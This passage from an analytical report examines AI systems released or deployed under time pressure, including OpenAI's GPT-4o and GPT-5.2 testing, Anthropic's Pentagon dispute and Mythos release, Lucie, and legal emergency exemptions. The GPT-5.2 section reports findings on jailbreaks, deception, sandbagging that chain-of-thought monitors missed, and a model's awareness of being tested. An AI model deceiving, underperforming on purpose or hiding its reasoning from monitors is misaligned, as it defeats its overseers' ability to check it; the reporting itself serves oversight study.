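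The contract terms worked as a safeguard only in a narrow sense. Anthropic kept the two restrictions, and its refusal made the Pentagon's demand public. But the terms did not prohibit decision support, so they did not limit Claude's reported role in proposing targets in Iran. They also applied only to Anthropic's product. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, about a month after its deadline, and had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Such a restriction can stop a military from doing something only if every capable supplier insists on it.

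The seven-month period showed how much the Pentagon depended on a product it had adopted in less than a year. That dependence gave Anthropic some bargaining power and supports the Pentagon's worry about relying on a supplier that might refuse. The replacement was also rushed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a "fast-tracked migration" to other companies' models. Experience with Claude in Maven is weak evidence about how a different model will perform there, so the new models needed their own tests.

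Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and other suppliers will have noticed. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The outcome will determine whether a company that refuses a military use risks only the contract or may also have its products excluded from the work of other military contractors.

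## AI models released for a summit or ahead of a rival

Companies such as Anthropic set their own launch dates and can postpone a launch if testing runs late, but an international summit or a rival's launch, whose timing they don't control, can make them reluctant to wait.

### Lucie, a chatbot withdrawn after two days

The French software company Linagora opened a French-language chatbot called Lucie to the public on 23 January 2025 and closed it two days later. World leaders were due in Paris on 10 February for the AI Action Summit. Linagora was developing Lucie with a consortium that included CNRS, the national research centre. The government supported the project through France 2030, a €54 billion investment programme.

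Users soon found absurd answers and shared them online. Guy (2025), in *French AI chatbot taken offline after wild answers led to online ridicule*, reports that Lucie described cow's eggs as a healthy source of protein and gave the answer to 5 × (3 + 2) as 17, the result of ignoring the brackets. Sugy (2025), in *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul*, adds that it put the weight of the holes in a Gruyère cheese at 10 to 20 grams and would talk like Adolf Hitler if a user asked it to.

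Linagora released Lucie before finishing its training. Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The resulting raw model can continue a text but is not good at answering questions. They then train it on examples of requests with good replies, a stage called instruction tuning. In its apology, Linagora said it had known that Lucie's instruction tuning was "only partial" but had wrongly thought it could open the site anyway. It had also known that Lucie reasoned poorly, and admitted that it should have warned users. The incomplete tuning probably explains the cow's eggs, because a raw model tends to continue from whatever a question assumes.

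Linagora said it had opened the site partly to collect data for instruction tuning. Developers need to know what real people ask, but invited testers could have supplied the same data without the public embarrassment. After the closure, Linagora's general director, Michel-Marie Maudet, told CNN that the team would test the next version in private first.

Sabatou, a member of parliament from the far-right National Rally, made the best case for the company. In *Idéologisation de l'IA au détriment de la rationalité scientifique*, a written question to the government, he called such errors normal in a test phase and said Lucie was no worse than earlier models at the same stage. His main complaint was that programmers had written left-wing bias into the code, although such bias usually comes from the text a model is trained on. The defence would be stronger if the public had known that Lucie was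 a research prototype. Instead, an education ministry account on X had announced the opening and said that Lucie should be adapted for schools during 2025. Linagora said afterwards that the ministry was not yet involved.

### Was the summit the reason?

The dates suggest that Linagora timed Lucie's release for the AI Action Summit. *ELEVATE* (2025), the newsletter of the trade association Hub France IA, lists a Linagora conference on open-source AI in Paris on 22 January. Linagora opened Lucie to the public the next day. The conference invitation, Linagora's *POSAIS*, described the event as "a key precursor to the AI Action Summit". According to Le Bonbon's *"Lucie," the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025), the public trial was meant to last a month, so it would still have been running when leaders arrived for the summit.

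But Linagora also had reasons to hurry that had nothing to do with the summit. Linagora (2024) had promised the model for April 2024 in conference slides, and Maudet moved the date to June in a later talk. By January 2025 the project was nine months behind its first date, it had public money, and the company had already presented a logo showing Lucie in a blue, white and red shawl. In the parts of the apology that Sugy and Guy quote, Linagora blames its own enthusiasm and does not mention the summit, so the summit's role is inferred from the timing. The summit may well have influenced the choice of week, but a project this late might have opened too early anyway.

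Maudet had also promised that teams from CNRS and INRIA, the national computer science institute, would evaluate Lucie independently before its release. Neither Sugy nor Guy mentions such an evaluation, though a short test of primary-school arithmetic would have shown that the chatbot was not ready.

Its makers said the deployment was premature, but it did little damage because the answers were obviously wrong and Linagora could switch off the site immediately. Public ridicule worked as a safeguard within two days, far faster than the courts did in the Cardiff and West Bengal cases.

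The Indian start-up Sarvam AI also presented two large language models at the next summit in the series, the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That alone does not make the launch comparable to Lucie's, because a company can finish a model in good time and still wait for a large audience. Lucie's deployment was premature because Linagora knew the model was unfinished.

### GPT-4o and the week of testing

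Public ridicule offers much less protection against the dangers of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Someone who used such a model to help make a biological weapon would have no reason to post its answer online, so developers have to look for dangerous abilities before release.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously. It also set up the Preparedness Framework, a procedure to check for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first major model to go through the framework.

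A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the Sun Journal, uses the accounts of three unnamed people to describe how OpenAI tested a model before its launch. The company's leaders had set the launch date, and members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet it. OpenAI sent out invitations to a launch party before the testing began. The testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, although employees complained. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

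OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The investigation does not say whether the leaders chose the date for that reason.

A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said the company had run extensive internal and external tests and held back some audio and visual features for further safety work. An unnamed member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the timing was "squeezed" and not the best way to do it.

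He also said that in the weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that work could start as soon as the model was ready. OpenAI's leaders, he said, had agreed in April to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming.

The fallback plan is the strongest part of OpenAI's defence. It allowed the company to keep its launch date without releasing the newest version. Ofqual prepared no such option for its exam grades. But OpenAI's plan depended on somebody recognising an alarming result in time. The company had warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the scores and advises the leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse them.

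Both sides agree that testing took a week but disagree about whether that was enough. Many employees were dismayed even though they expected GPT-4o to pass. That expectation was reasonable, and it makes the early party invitations look less reckless. But people might stop taking a test seriously if they all assume the result will be good. If the launch date has also been announced within the company, a tester with an ambiguous finding has to argue against both the expected result and the date.

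OpenAI clearly relaxed its review by compressing the tests, but it is less clear that the deployment was premature, because the company completed the evaluations before launch and had a tested version in reserve. Two former employees thought the problem went beyond one model. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on the long-term risks of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

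### The "code red" of December 2025

OpenAI came under more open pressure after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, which outperformed OpenAI's best model on many *benchmarks*, the standard tests for comparing models. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent employees a memo declaring a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he asked for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, the company was worried about losing traffic and market share.

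GPT-5.2 came out ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. The Verge had reported, according to Sun (2025), that OpenAI moved the planned release from later in December to the 9th. If so, the company released the model at most three weeks early.

OpenAI denied that the memo had determined the release date. Fidji Simo, then head of its applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Business customers, including Shopify and Zoom, had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the memo. One outside reviewer said he had access from 25 November.

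OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.2 in response to the code red, but it could have moved up the launch of a nearly finished model. The Verge's sources and Simo disagree only about whether it did so.

Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2, but executives overruled them, according to The Wall Street Journal. Nothing in these reports suggests that the employees thought the model was dangerous. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a critical review of the model, says the report could describe a reckless push or just three people out of 25 who wanted a few more weeks. Its author saw no sign of recklessness. Users did find faults that more work might have fixed, mainly that the model was slow.

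Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Google's model hurt OpenAI less than Altman had feared. OpenAI's "code red" was also not unusual. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that it used such declarations to focus employees on a single goal. A "code red" at OpenAI is therefore closer to a management technique than to an emergency like the pandemic, when hospitals could not choose how urgent their situation was.

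### What OpenAI published about GPT-5.2

On release day, OpenAI also published a *system card*, a report on a model's safety tests. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers two versions of GPT-5.2: Instant, which answers quickly, and Thinking, which first works through a problem in writing. The table gives some of the results, along with the limits that OpenAI acknowledged or that follow from its description of the method.

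| What OpenAI tested | Result | Limit of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to known *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals | Thinking did better than its predecessor, Instant did worse | The automatic grader made some of the errors |
| Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in emails and other tools | Nearly perfect scores | The test attacks came from the same data set as the training examples |
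| Deception in trial ChatGPT traffic (Thinking) | 1.6% | Software looked for it in the model's written reasoning |
| Nine simulated break-ins to computer networks | Succeeded in six | The networks had no active defences |

OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 Thinking as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its framework calls for special safeguards. It did this without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It judged the model's cybersecurity capability to be below High.

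Two outside organisations also tested the model. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.2 solved all of the company's simulated network attack challenges and 73% of its challenges in avoiding detection. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, concluded that the model was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe by scheming against its developers, but also found that it might be more aware of being tested than some earlier models. This slightly weakens Apollo's conclusion, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

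OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 a lot for a model that followed its predecessor so closely, and it reused most of the method from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The system card does not give the number of days the tests took, which is needed to compare GPT-5.2 with GPT-4o.

OpenAI released the Instant version knowing that it resisted some jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant, mainly for requests about illicit activities, and said it would investigate for future updates. The release was defensible because the model still did better than the October version. But it shows how frequent releases can lead a company to leave a known fault to be fixed in a later model.

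On 24 April 2026, more than four months after the release, OpenAI added a section on whether people can monitor the model by reading its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. On average, monitoring worked somewhat less well for GPT-5.2 Thinking than for GPT-5 Thinking, and it worked much less well in tests of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. OpenAI reviewed cases the monitoring software had missed and judged them to be real. In some, the model wrote that it should not use a hint it had been given, but its answers suggested that the hint had affected them.

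The late result means that the 1.6% deception rate OpenAI reported for ChatGPT traffic on release day could be too low. OpenAI had measured it with software that reads the chain of thought, and if the model sometimes underperforms without leaving a trace there, it may also deceive without leaving one. OpenAI can fairly reply that some of the test methods were not ready in December; a paper from 2026 describes one of the two sets of tests. Still, users had relied on the model for months before OpenAI published the finding.

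The evidence does not show that OpenAI cut short the safety review of GPT-5.2 because of Google. In the dangerous skills that OpenAI tested, the model was also roughly level with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model already on the market, so its release probably added little risk. The review's author worried more about the pace of releases, and doubted that each model would get proper attention if OpenAI released a new one every month. His concern is close to Vaughan's account of NASA, where each safe flight made the next compromise easier to accept. One uneventful release is not enough to tell whether the same thing is happening at OpenAI.

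### What the companies promised to do if a rival did not wait

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules about when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, and both have had to decide how those rules apply if a competitor ignores the danger.

Under the version of its Preparedness Framework adopted in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to announce the change publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

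The clause is based on the idea that only *additional* risk matters. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company protects nobody by refusing the same help. This is sometimes true, but two models are rarely perfect substitutes. A would-be attacker may find one easier to use or cheaper, or may live in a country where only one is available. One company may also be better at detecting misuse.

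The larger problem is that the least careful developer sets the baseline for later releases. Suppose one company releases a model with weak safeguards and a second responds with slightly stronger ones. A third can then compare itself with both, and each later company can truthfully say it added little to the risk. The clause's public announcement is its most useful part because it gives governments and the public a chance to object before the lower standard becomes normal. OpenAI still judges for itself whether the other conditions are met.

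The clause also covers only one of the ways a rival can affect a review. The releases of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 raised questions about another, the time allowed for testing. A company can give its testers fewer days to check whether its safeguards work without invoking the clause, even if it keeps every safeguard on its list, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5.2 as High in biology.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its main reason was that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

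This argument assumes that the others would carry on and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the technology safer. The first assumption is plausible given how OpenAI reacted to Gemini 3. The second is much harder to test, and Anthropic has a financial interest in believing it. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause is easy to make when no pause is needed, so its value depended on Anthropic keeping it once pausing became difficult.

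In the same month, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to remove two restrictions from its contract, although doing so put its business at risk. The company was evidently willing to insist on limits alone when it thought they would achieve something. The difference may be that a supplier can refuse one customer and keep competing, whereas a developer that stops training could lose its place among the leading companies.

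Dropping its commitment to pause exposes Anthropic to criticism that a company with no such commitment avoids. But Anthropic changed the commitment openly, which is better than leaving it in place and ignoring it.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public. Anthropic said the model was far better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool.

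The restriction cost the developer revenue by keeping most paying customers from using the model. This is a reason to doubt that it was just advertising, although calling a model too dangerous to sell can make it sound more impressive.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Most people can therefore use the stronger model for ordinary work, but the protection depends on how accurately the system sorts requests. A filter that is too strict will also hinder people who defend computer systems, because they often ask the same questions as attackers.

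The restriction had lasted about two months. The benefit of that time depends on how many flaws people fixed, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed. The software's maintainers, many of them volunteers, cannot work faster just because an AI model finds more flaws.

The release was still the most careful of those described here. Anthropic identified a specific danger and gave access only to people who could reduce it. It then added a safeguard against that danger before giving the public access, though nobody outside the company had forced it to wait.

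If Mythos was as strong as Anthropic said, the company was also in a good position to wait. A company with the leading model can delay its release for two months without falling behind, and can work with important customers in the meantime. OpenAI, by contrast, declared its code red when it thought it was losing. These are only two cases, and the companies differ in other ways, but they suggest that restraint is easiest for the company in the lead. This is a problem for a policy that relies on voluntary caution, because a company can lose its lead within months.

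Anthropic's point about internal use matters because much of the review described here is tied to a launch. OpenAI published its tests of GPT-5.2 on the day it released the model, and users found the model's faults only because they had access to it. A company that keeps a model for its own work avoids the pressure of a launch date but loses those outside checks, and its staff may still use the model to build the next one.

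## What the law allows when there is no time for review

France had to pass a new law before its police could try camera software at the Paris Olympics. Other authorities may not need a new law, because existing rules in the European Union and the United States let officials use some AI systems before the normal review is complete.

### Using a high-risk system before its assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, a system is *high-risk* if it has a safety role in certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as dispatching ambulances. Before such a system is sold or used, its supplier must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For most uses on the list, suppliers do the assessment themselves.

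Article 46 of the EU AI Act allows a country's market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, to permit a specific system before the assessment is finished. The authority must receive a justified request, and the reasons must be exceptional and concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial sites and infrastructure. The permission applies only in that country, for a "limited period" of unspecified length while the supplier completes the assessment.

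The supplier gets more time to complete the procedure but must still meet the requirements. The authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system already meets them, which is a strange condition because the assessment is meant to establish that. A careful authority will ask for most of the documents needed for the full assessment, but the article does not specify how much evidence is enough, so a hurried authority could rely on the supplier's assurances.

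The authority must then inform the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the permission counts as justified. Otherwise the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and decides. If it finds the permission unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

Police and civil protection authorities can start using an AI system before they have permission if there is an urgent and exceptional public security reason, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or safety. They must ask for permission during or after the use "without undue delay", but there is no fixed deadline. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced.

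Medical devices and some other products have their own EU laws, and only the exemptions in those laws apply to them. So in another pandemic, a hospital could not use Article 46 of the AI Act for an AI tool that was part of a medical device.

### Why Article 46 matters little before December 2027

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the sections of the AI Act that define high-risk systems and set duties for them. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

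The Omnibus did not postpone Article 46, which is in a later section of the same chapter, as Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)* sets out. The article has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, but it exempts suppliers from an assessment they do not yet have to complete.

Even after December 2027, many systems will not need the exemption. If a supplier has lawfully sold or put into service a single unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This grace period spares cities from replacing equipment they have just bought. It also gives suppliers a reason to get a first unit onto the market by 1 December 2027, even if the product would benefit from a few more months of testing.

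### A city three days before New Year's Eve

Suppose on 28 December 2027 a city wants new software for its New Year's Eve party. The software monitors the crowd through cameras, estimates where a crush may develop and decides where to send each first-aid team. It is on the Act's high-risk list because it sets priorities for emergency services. Software that only counted people might not be on the list, and the city could then switch it on without asking for permission. The supplier has not sold this model before and has not finished the assessment.

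The city asks the market surveillance authority for permission and must first show an exceptional reason. Preventing a crush protects life, but New Year's Eve comes every year, so the request would be much stronger if something had changed at short notice, such as the old monitoring system breaking down on 27 December. The authority must also conclude within three days that the software meets the Act's requirements. That may be possible if the supplier has a full set of test results from similar crowds and only formalities remain. If the tests are missing, the authority should refuse.

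If the authority agrees on 29 December and informs the Commission the same day, the other countries have until 13 January to object, almost two weeks after the party ends. An objection could stop the city from using the software at its next event, but the national authority is the only outside check on its use at this one.

The city's events department could not use the faster route, which is open only to police and civil protection authorities. The fire brigade might qualify if national law treats it as a civil protection authority, but a large crowd alone is not an imminent threat. If police received a credible warning of an attack on 31 December, they could start the software that evening and request permission afterwards.

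If they do so and the authority refuses on 3 January, the deployment will already be over, and nobody can undo a decision to send a first-aid team to the wrong end of the square. The police must still discard the results, which protects the people who appear in them. But discarding them also removes much of the evidence of how often the software was wrong, the kind of evidence that made it possible to judge the cameras in Cardiff and Paris.

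The supplier does this type of assessment itself, so it could also meet the date by rushing the remaining tests, declaring that the software complies and selling it to the city without an exemption. A city that asks for permission under Article 46 may therefore get more outside scrutiny than one whose supplier finished just in time.

### Facial recognition and the 24-hour rule

If the city's police wanted the software to recognise faces, much stricter rules would apply. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls narrow. They cover searches for missing people and victims of certain crimes, serious threats such as a terrorist attack, and searches for suspects in serious crimes. Even then, a member state must have passed a national law allowing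 such use, and it can choose stricter limits or a complete ban.

Under *Article 5*, police normally need permission for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In a justified situation of urgency, they may start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. Under *Recital 35*, in the Act's preamble, urgent use is limited to the "absolute minimum necessary", and police should explain why they could not have asked earlier.

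A police force would find it difficult to give that explanation for a football final. South Wales Police knew the date of the 2017 match months in advance, and their watchlist included people who were merely of interest to the police. Under the EU rules, a force in that position would have had time to go to a judge, who would probably have rejected much of the list.

The deadline applies to the police request, not to the judge's decision. A one-day event could therefore be over before the judge decides, as in the city's case. According to Biometric Update, the law professor Douwe Korff sees another weakness. He argues that developers can test such systems in *regulatory sandboxes*, which are trials under official supervision, without assessing their impact on fundamental rights or entering them in a database. He fears that police could then use such a system in an emergency.

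### Waivers in US federal agencies

OMB, the White House budget office, set the American rules for civilian agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The rules apply to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used to diagnose patients, identify criminal suspects or pick out faces in public places is high-impact. Agencies had a year to introduce seven minimum practices for such systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a chance for people to appeal. An agency must safely stop using any system that does not comply.

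An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system after assessing the risks. The officer must state in writing either that the practice would make people less safe or endanger their rights overall, or that it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground makes sense when delay is dangerous, for instance when a wildfire is approaching and a half-tested forecasting tool is better than none. The second does not require an emergency, so an agency with a large backlog of applications might argue that testing impedes its critical operations.

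The waiver has no end date, but the officer must confirm every year that it is still valid. The officer cannot leave the decision to a subordinate and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, with the evidence. The waiver does not need OMB's approval. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as the law allows, or announce that it has no waivers.

Pilot projects are exempt from the seven practices, with no waiver needed, if they are "of limited scale and duration", a phrase OMB does not define in numbers. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot, and the agency should let people opt out when possible and follow the practices where it can. These rules do not apply to intelligence agencies.

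The published summaries should make it possible to count waivers across the government, but there is no known count. There is also no known memorandum replacing M-25-21.

### Autonomous weapons and "urgent military need"

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons from design to use, requires a senior review for certain weapons in addition to the standard weapons review. According to the Congressional Research Service, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before troops receive it. The defence website War on the Rocks notes that non-lethal systems and those that defend bases and ships are exempt from the senior review.

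The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense (2023) reports. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the publication that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, offers another explanation, which is that no part of the Pentagon had tried to meet the 11 extra requirements for a proposal, each of which called for considerable evidence. There is no known public list of waivers that would settle the question.

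On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the update as pending in late July. No new version was publicly known by early December, so the January 2023 text apparently still applies. It is the most recent version listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

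The update's definitions could matter more than its waiver. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but that the military fields them as semi-autonomous because its doctrine requires a person to be involved. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under that definition, some targeting software might need a senior review, or a waiver if there was no time for one. A tool that only proposes targets to an officer, as the Pentagon's Maven system reportedly did in Iran, currently needs neither.

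### The rules compared

| Rule | Outside approval | Time limit | Record | Consequence of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 46, normal route | National authority, before use | "Limited period", no number of days | Notice to the Commission and other EU countries | No use; if the Commission objects later, the authority withdraws permission |
| Article 46, urgent route | National authority, during or after use | Request "without undue delay" | The same, without sensitive police data | Stop at once and discard all results |
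| Article 5, urgent route | Court or independent authority, after use has begun | Request within 24 hours | Notice to two national authorities | Stop at once and delete all data and results |
| M-25-21 waiver | None; the agency's own officer decides | None, but yearly confirmation | Report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary | No outside body to refuse; the officer can revoke the waiver |
| Directive 3000.09 waiver | None outside the Pentagon | None known | No public list known | None known |

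Article 5 is the strictest of these rules because it requires an outside decision, sets a deadline in hours and includes a duty to delete. M-25-21 has the best provision for public records, since Article 46 notices go to governments, not citizens. The Pentagon's waiver covers the most dangerous systems but, as far as the public can tell, is the weakest on all four features.

### Are the exemptions too easy to use?

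If a dam is failing and a civil protection service has software that predicts which streets will flood first, few people would want the service to wait for the supplier's paperwork. Without a legal exemption, officials would have to break the law or leave the tool unused, and those who broke it would have good reason to hide it. Article 46 lets them use the tool but requires them to report it afterwards. Unlike a law for a single event, a standing rule also lets lawmakers agree on the conditions before a deadline or a particular product puts pressure on them. The FDA's emergency authorizations during the pandemic worked on the same principle.

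The military case for a waiver is that an enemy might attack in a way that leaves no time for review. If a new type of drone is killing troops, and the standing exemptions do not cover an autonomous defence that could stop it, more troops could die during a review designed for peacetime. A senior official who answers to the defense secretary and the president decides whether to waive the review.

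Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, lists the Pentagon's waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes". The Harvard Human Rights Clinic adds that there is little transparency about the reviews. War on the Rocks defends the approval requirements as common sense, which is a good argument for the review and also a reason to hesitate before waiving it. The word "urgent" may also be coming to mean less. In January 2026, weeks before the war with Iran, the Pentagon issued three memoranda that the law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), describes as a "wartime-speed agenda" for AI. If the whole department works at wartime speed, officials will find it easier to call any given need urgent.

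Civilian agencies have a similar conflict of interest. M-25-21 gives the chief AI officer both the job of promoting AI and the power to waive the memo's safeguards. An officer whose superiors want a system running by a certain date will find it hard to refuse a waiver, and OMB learns of the waiver only after it is granted.

For tournaments and elections, the most important gap is that none of these rules clearly excludes urgency that officials have created themselves. An organiser who starts testing a year late really does have no time left in the final week. An authority applying Article 46 could decide that a date known for years is not an exceptional reason, but the article does not require it to. The EU could close much of this gap by expecting applicants under Article 46 to explain why they could not have requested authorisation sooner, as it already expects of police who use facial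 recognition.

Authorities have hardly needed Article 46 yet, so it is too early to know how often they will misuse it. They may avoid review more often by staying outside the rules than by asking for an exemption. M-25-21, for example, does not count software as AI if it follows only human-written rules. A US agency could set grades with a formula like Ofqual's, or flag citizens for misspelled names as the Indian election software did, without completing any of the seven practices. The agency would not need a waiver, so its public summaries would not mention the system.

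## Which safeguards held, and whether the events were the cause

Authorities have hardly used the AI Act's exemptions so far, so the best evidence about safeguards comes from the individual cases. The last column of the table lists how and when a safeguard affected each deployment.

| Event | System | Review relaxed | Result | Effect of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League final, Cardiff, 2017 | Live facial recognition | Less than five months to prepare, two small tests | Precision of 3% to 7% | Evaluation exposed errors in 2018; court limited use in 2020 |
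| World Cup, 2026 | Face entry, crowd software, anti-drone systems | Rights plans came late | No known error rates | No system known to have been stopped |
| Paris Olympics, 2024 | Algorithmic video surveillance | Special law, about four months of calibration | Good at intrusion, poor at bags, failed on fires and falls | Law limited use from the start; evaluation exposed faults in January 2025; permission lapsed that March, then returned |
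| Pandemic, 2020 | COVID-19 prediction models | Little outside testing | 90% of prognostic models at high risk of bias | Academic reviews exposed faults from April 2020 |
| Pandemic, 2020 | Epic's Deterioration Index | Many hospitals used it before checking it on the new disease | AUROC of 0.63 to 0.80 | Later tests exposed mixed results |
| Cancelled exams, England, 2020 | Ofqual's grading formula | Full method secret until results day | 39% of A-level grades lowered | Protest reversed it in four days |
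| Pandemic, Togo, 2020 | Aid selection by phone data | No appeal against a score | Reached 47% of the poorest, more than the alternatives | Researchers tested it before payments and exposed its errors in 2022 |
| West Bengal election, 2026 | Voter-roll software | No known accuracy check | 13.1 million flagged, 2.7 million removed | Court limited it from January 2026; 1,607 cleared in time |
| US election, 2024 | Chatbots | Already in public use | Many wrong answers | Companies limited answers before the vote |
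| US midterms, 2026 | AI-generated advertising | No general federal rule | Over 70% of 220 known videos undisclosed | Courts had weakened state limits in 2025 |
| War in Gaza, from 2023 | Lavender | 20-second checks, say officers; the IDF disputes this | About 10% wrong in one sample, say officers | Journalists exposed it in 2024 |
| War with Iran, 2026 | Maven with Claude | Most units began using Claude within a year | No public error rate | Contract terms limited other uses, not target selection |
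| Paris AI summit, 2025 | Lucie | Training unfinished | Absurd answers | Ridicule stopped it in two days |
| Competition with Google, 2024–2025 | GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 | One week of tests for GPT-4o; no proof of a cut for GPT-5.2 | OpenAI completed its tests of both | Press exposed the GPT-4o schedule after launch |
| No outside date, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None | Access for selected organisations only | Anthropic limited access for about two months |

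### Fast objections and slow courts

Public objection was the fastest safeguard. Thousands of English pupils and Lucie users could see the errors for themselves at the same time, and the people in charge could easily withdraw the systems. Objection works badly where any of these conditions is missing. For example, a man whom Lavender marked by mistake would not have known.

Courts can compel an authority that does not care about ridicule, but they need a claimant, evidence and time. Edward Bridges won his case three years after the Cardiff final. India's Supreme Court acted before West Bengal voted, but there were far more cases than its judges could hear. Courts also rule much more often on whether an authority had the legal power to use a system than on whether the system works. A police force that loses can therefore write clearer rules and start again, as South Wales Police did in 2023.

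Only limits written in advance applied from the first day. The Comité d'évaluation records that the French limits became tighter at every stage, as the bill went through the Council of State (the government's legal adviser), Parliament and the Constitutional Council, and then in the decrees and the purchasing contract. All this happened before the software was used at any event, and the ban on facial recognition held throughout the Games. The American ban on systematic voter removals in the last 90 days before a federal election is similarly in place before the event begins.

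But lawmakers can rewrite a limit, as the French Parliament did twice, and a limit has little effect if nobody enforces it. Most of the World Cup host cities missed FIFA's deadline for human rights plans even after FIFA extended it.

Companies mostly kept their own commitments when doing so required little sacrifice or when they were ahead. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by sending voters to an official website. Anthropic held back Mythos when it appeared to have a lead, but dropped its promise to pause training when keeping it would have required a large sacrifice. The main exception is Anthropic's refusal to change its Pentagon contract, a commitment it kept despite serious consequences for the company.

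### Evaluations that did not decide anything

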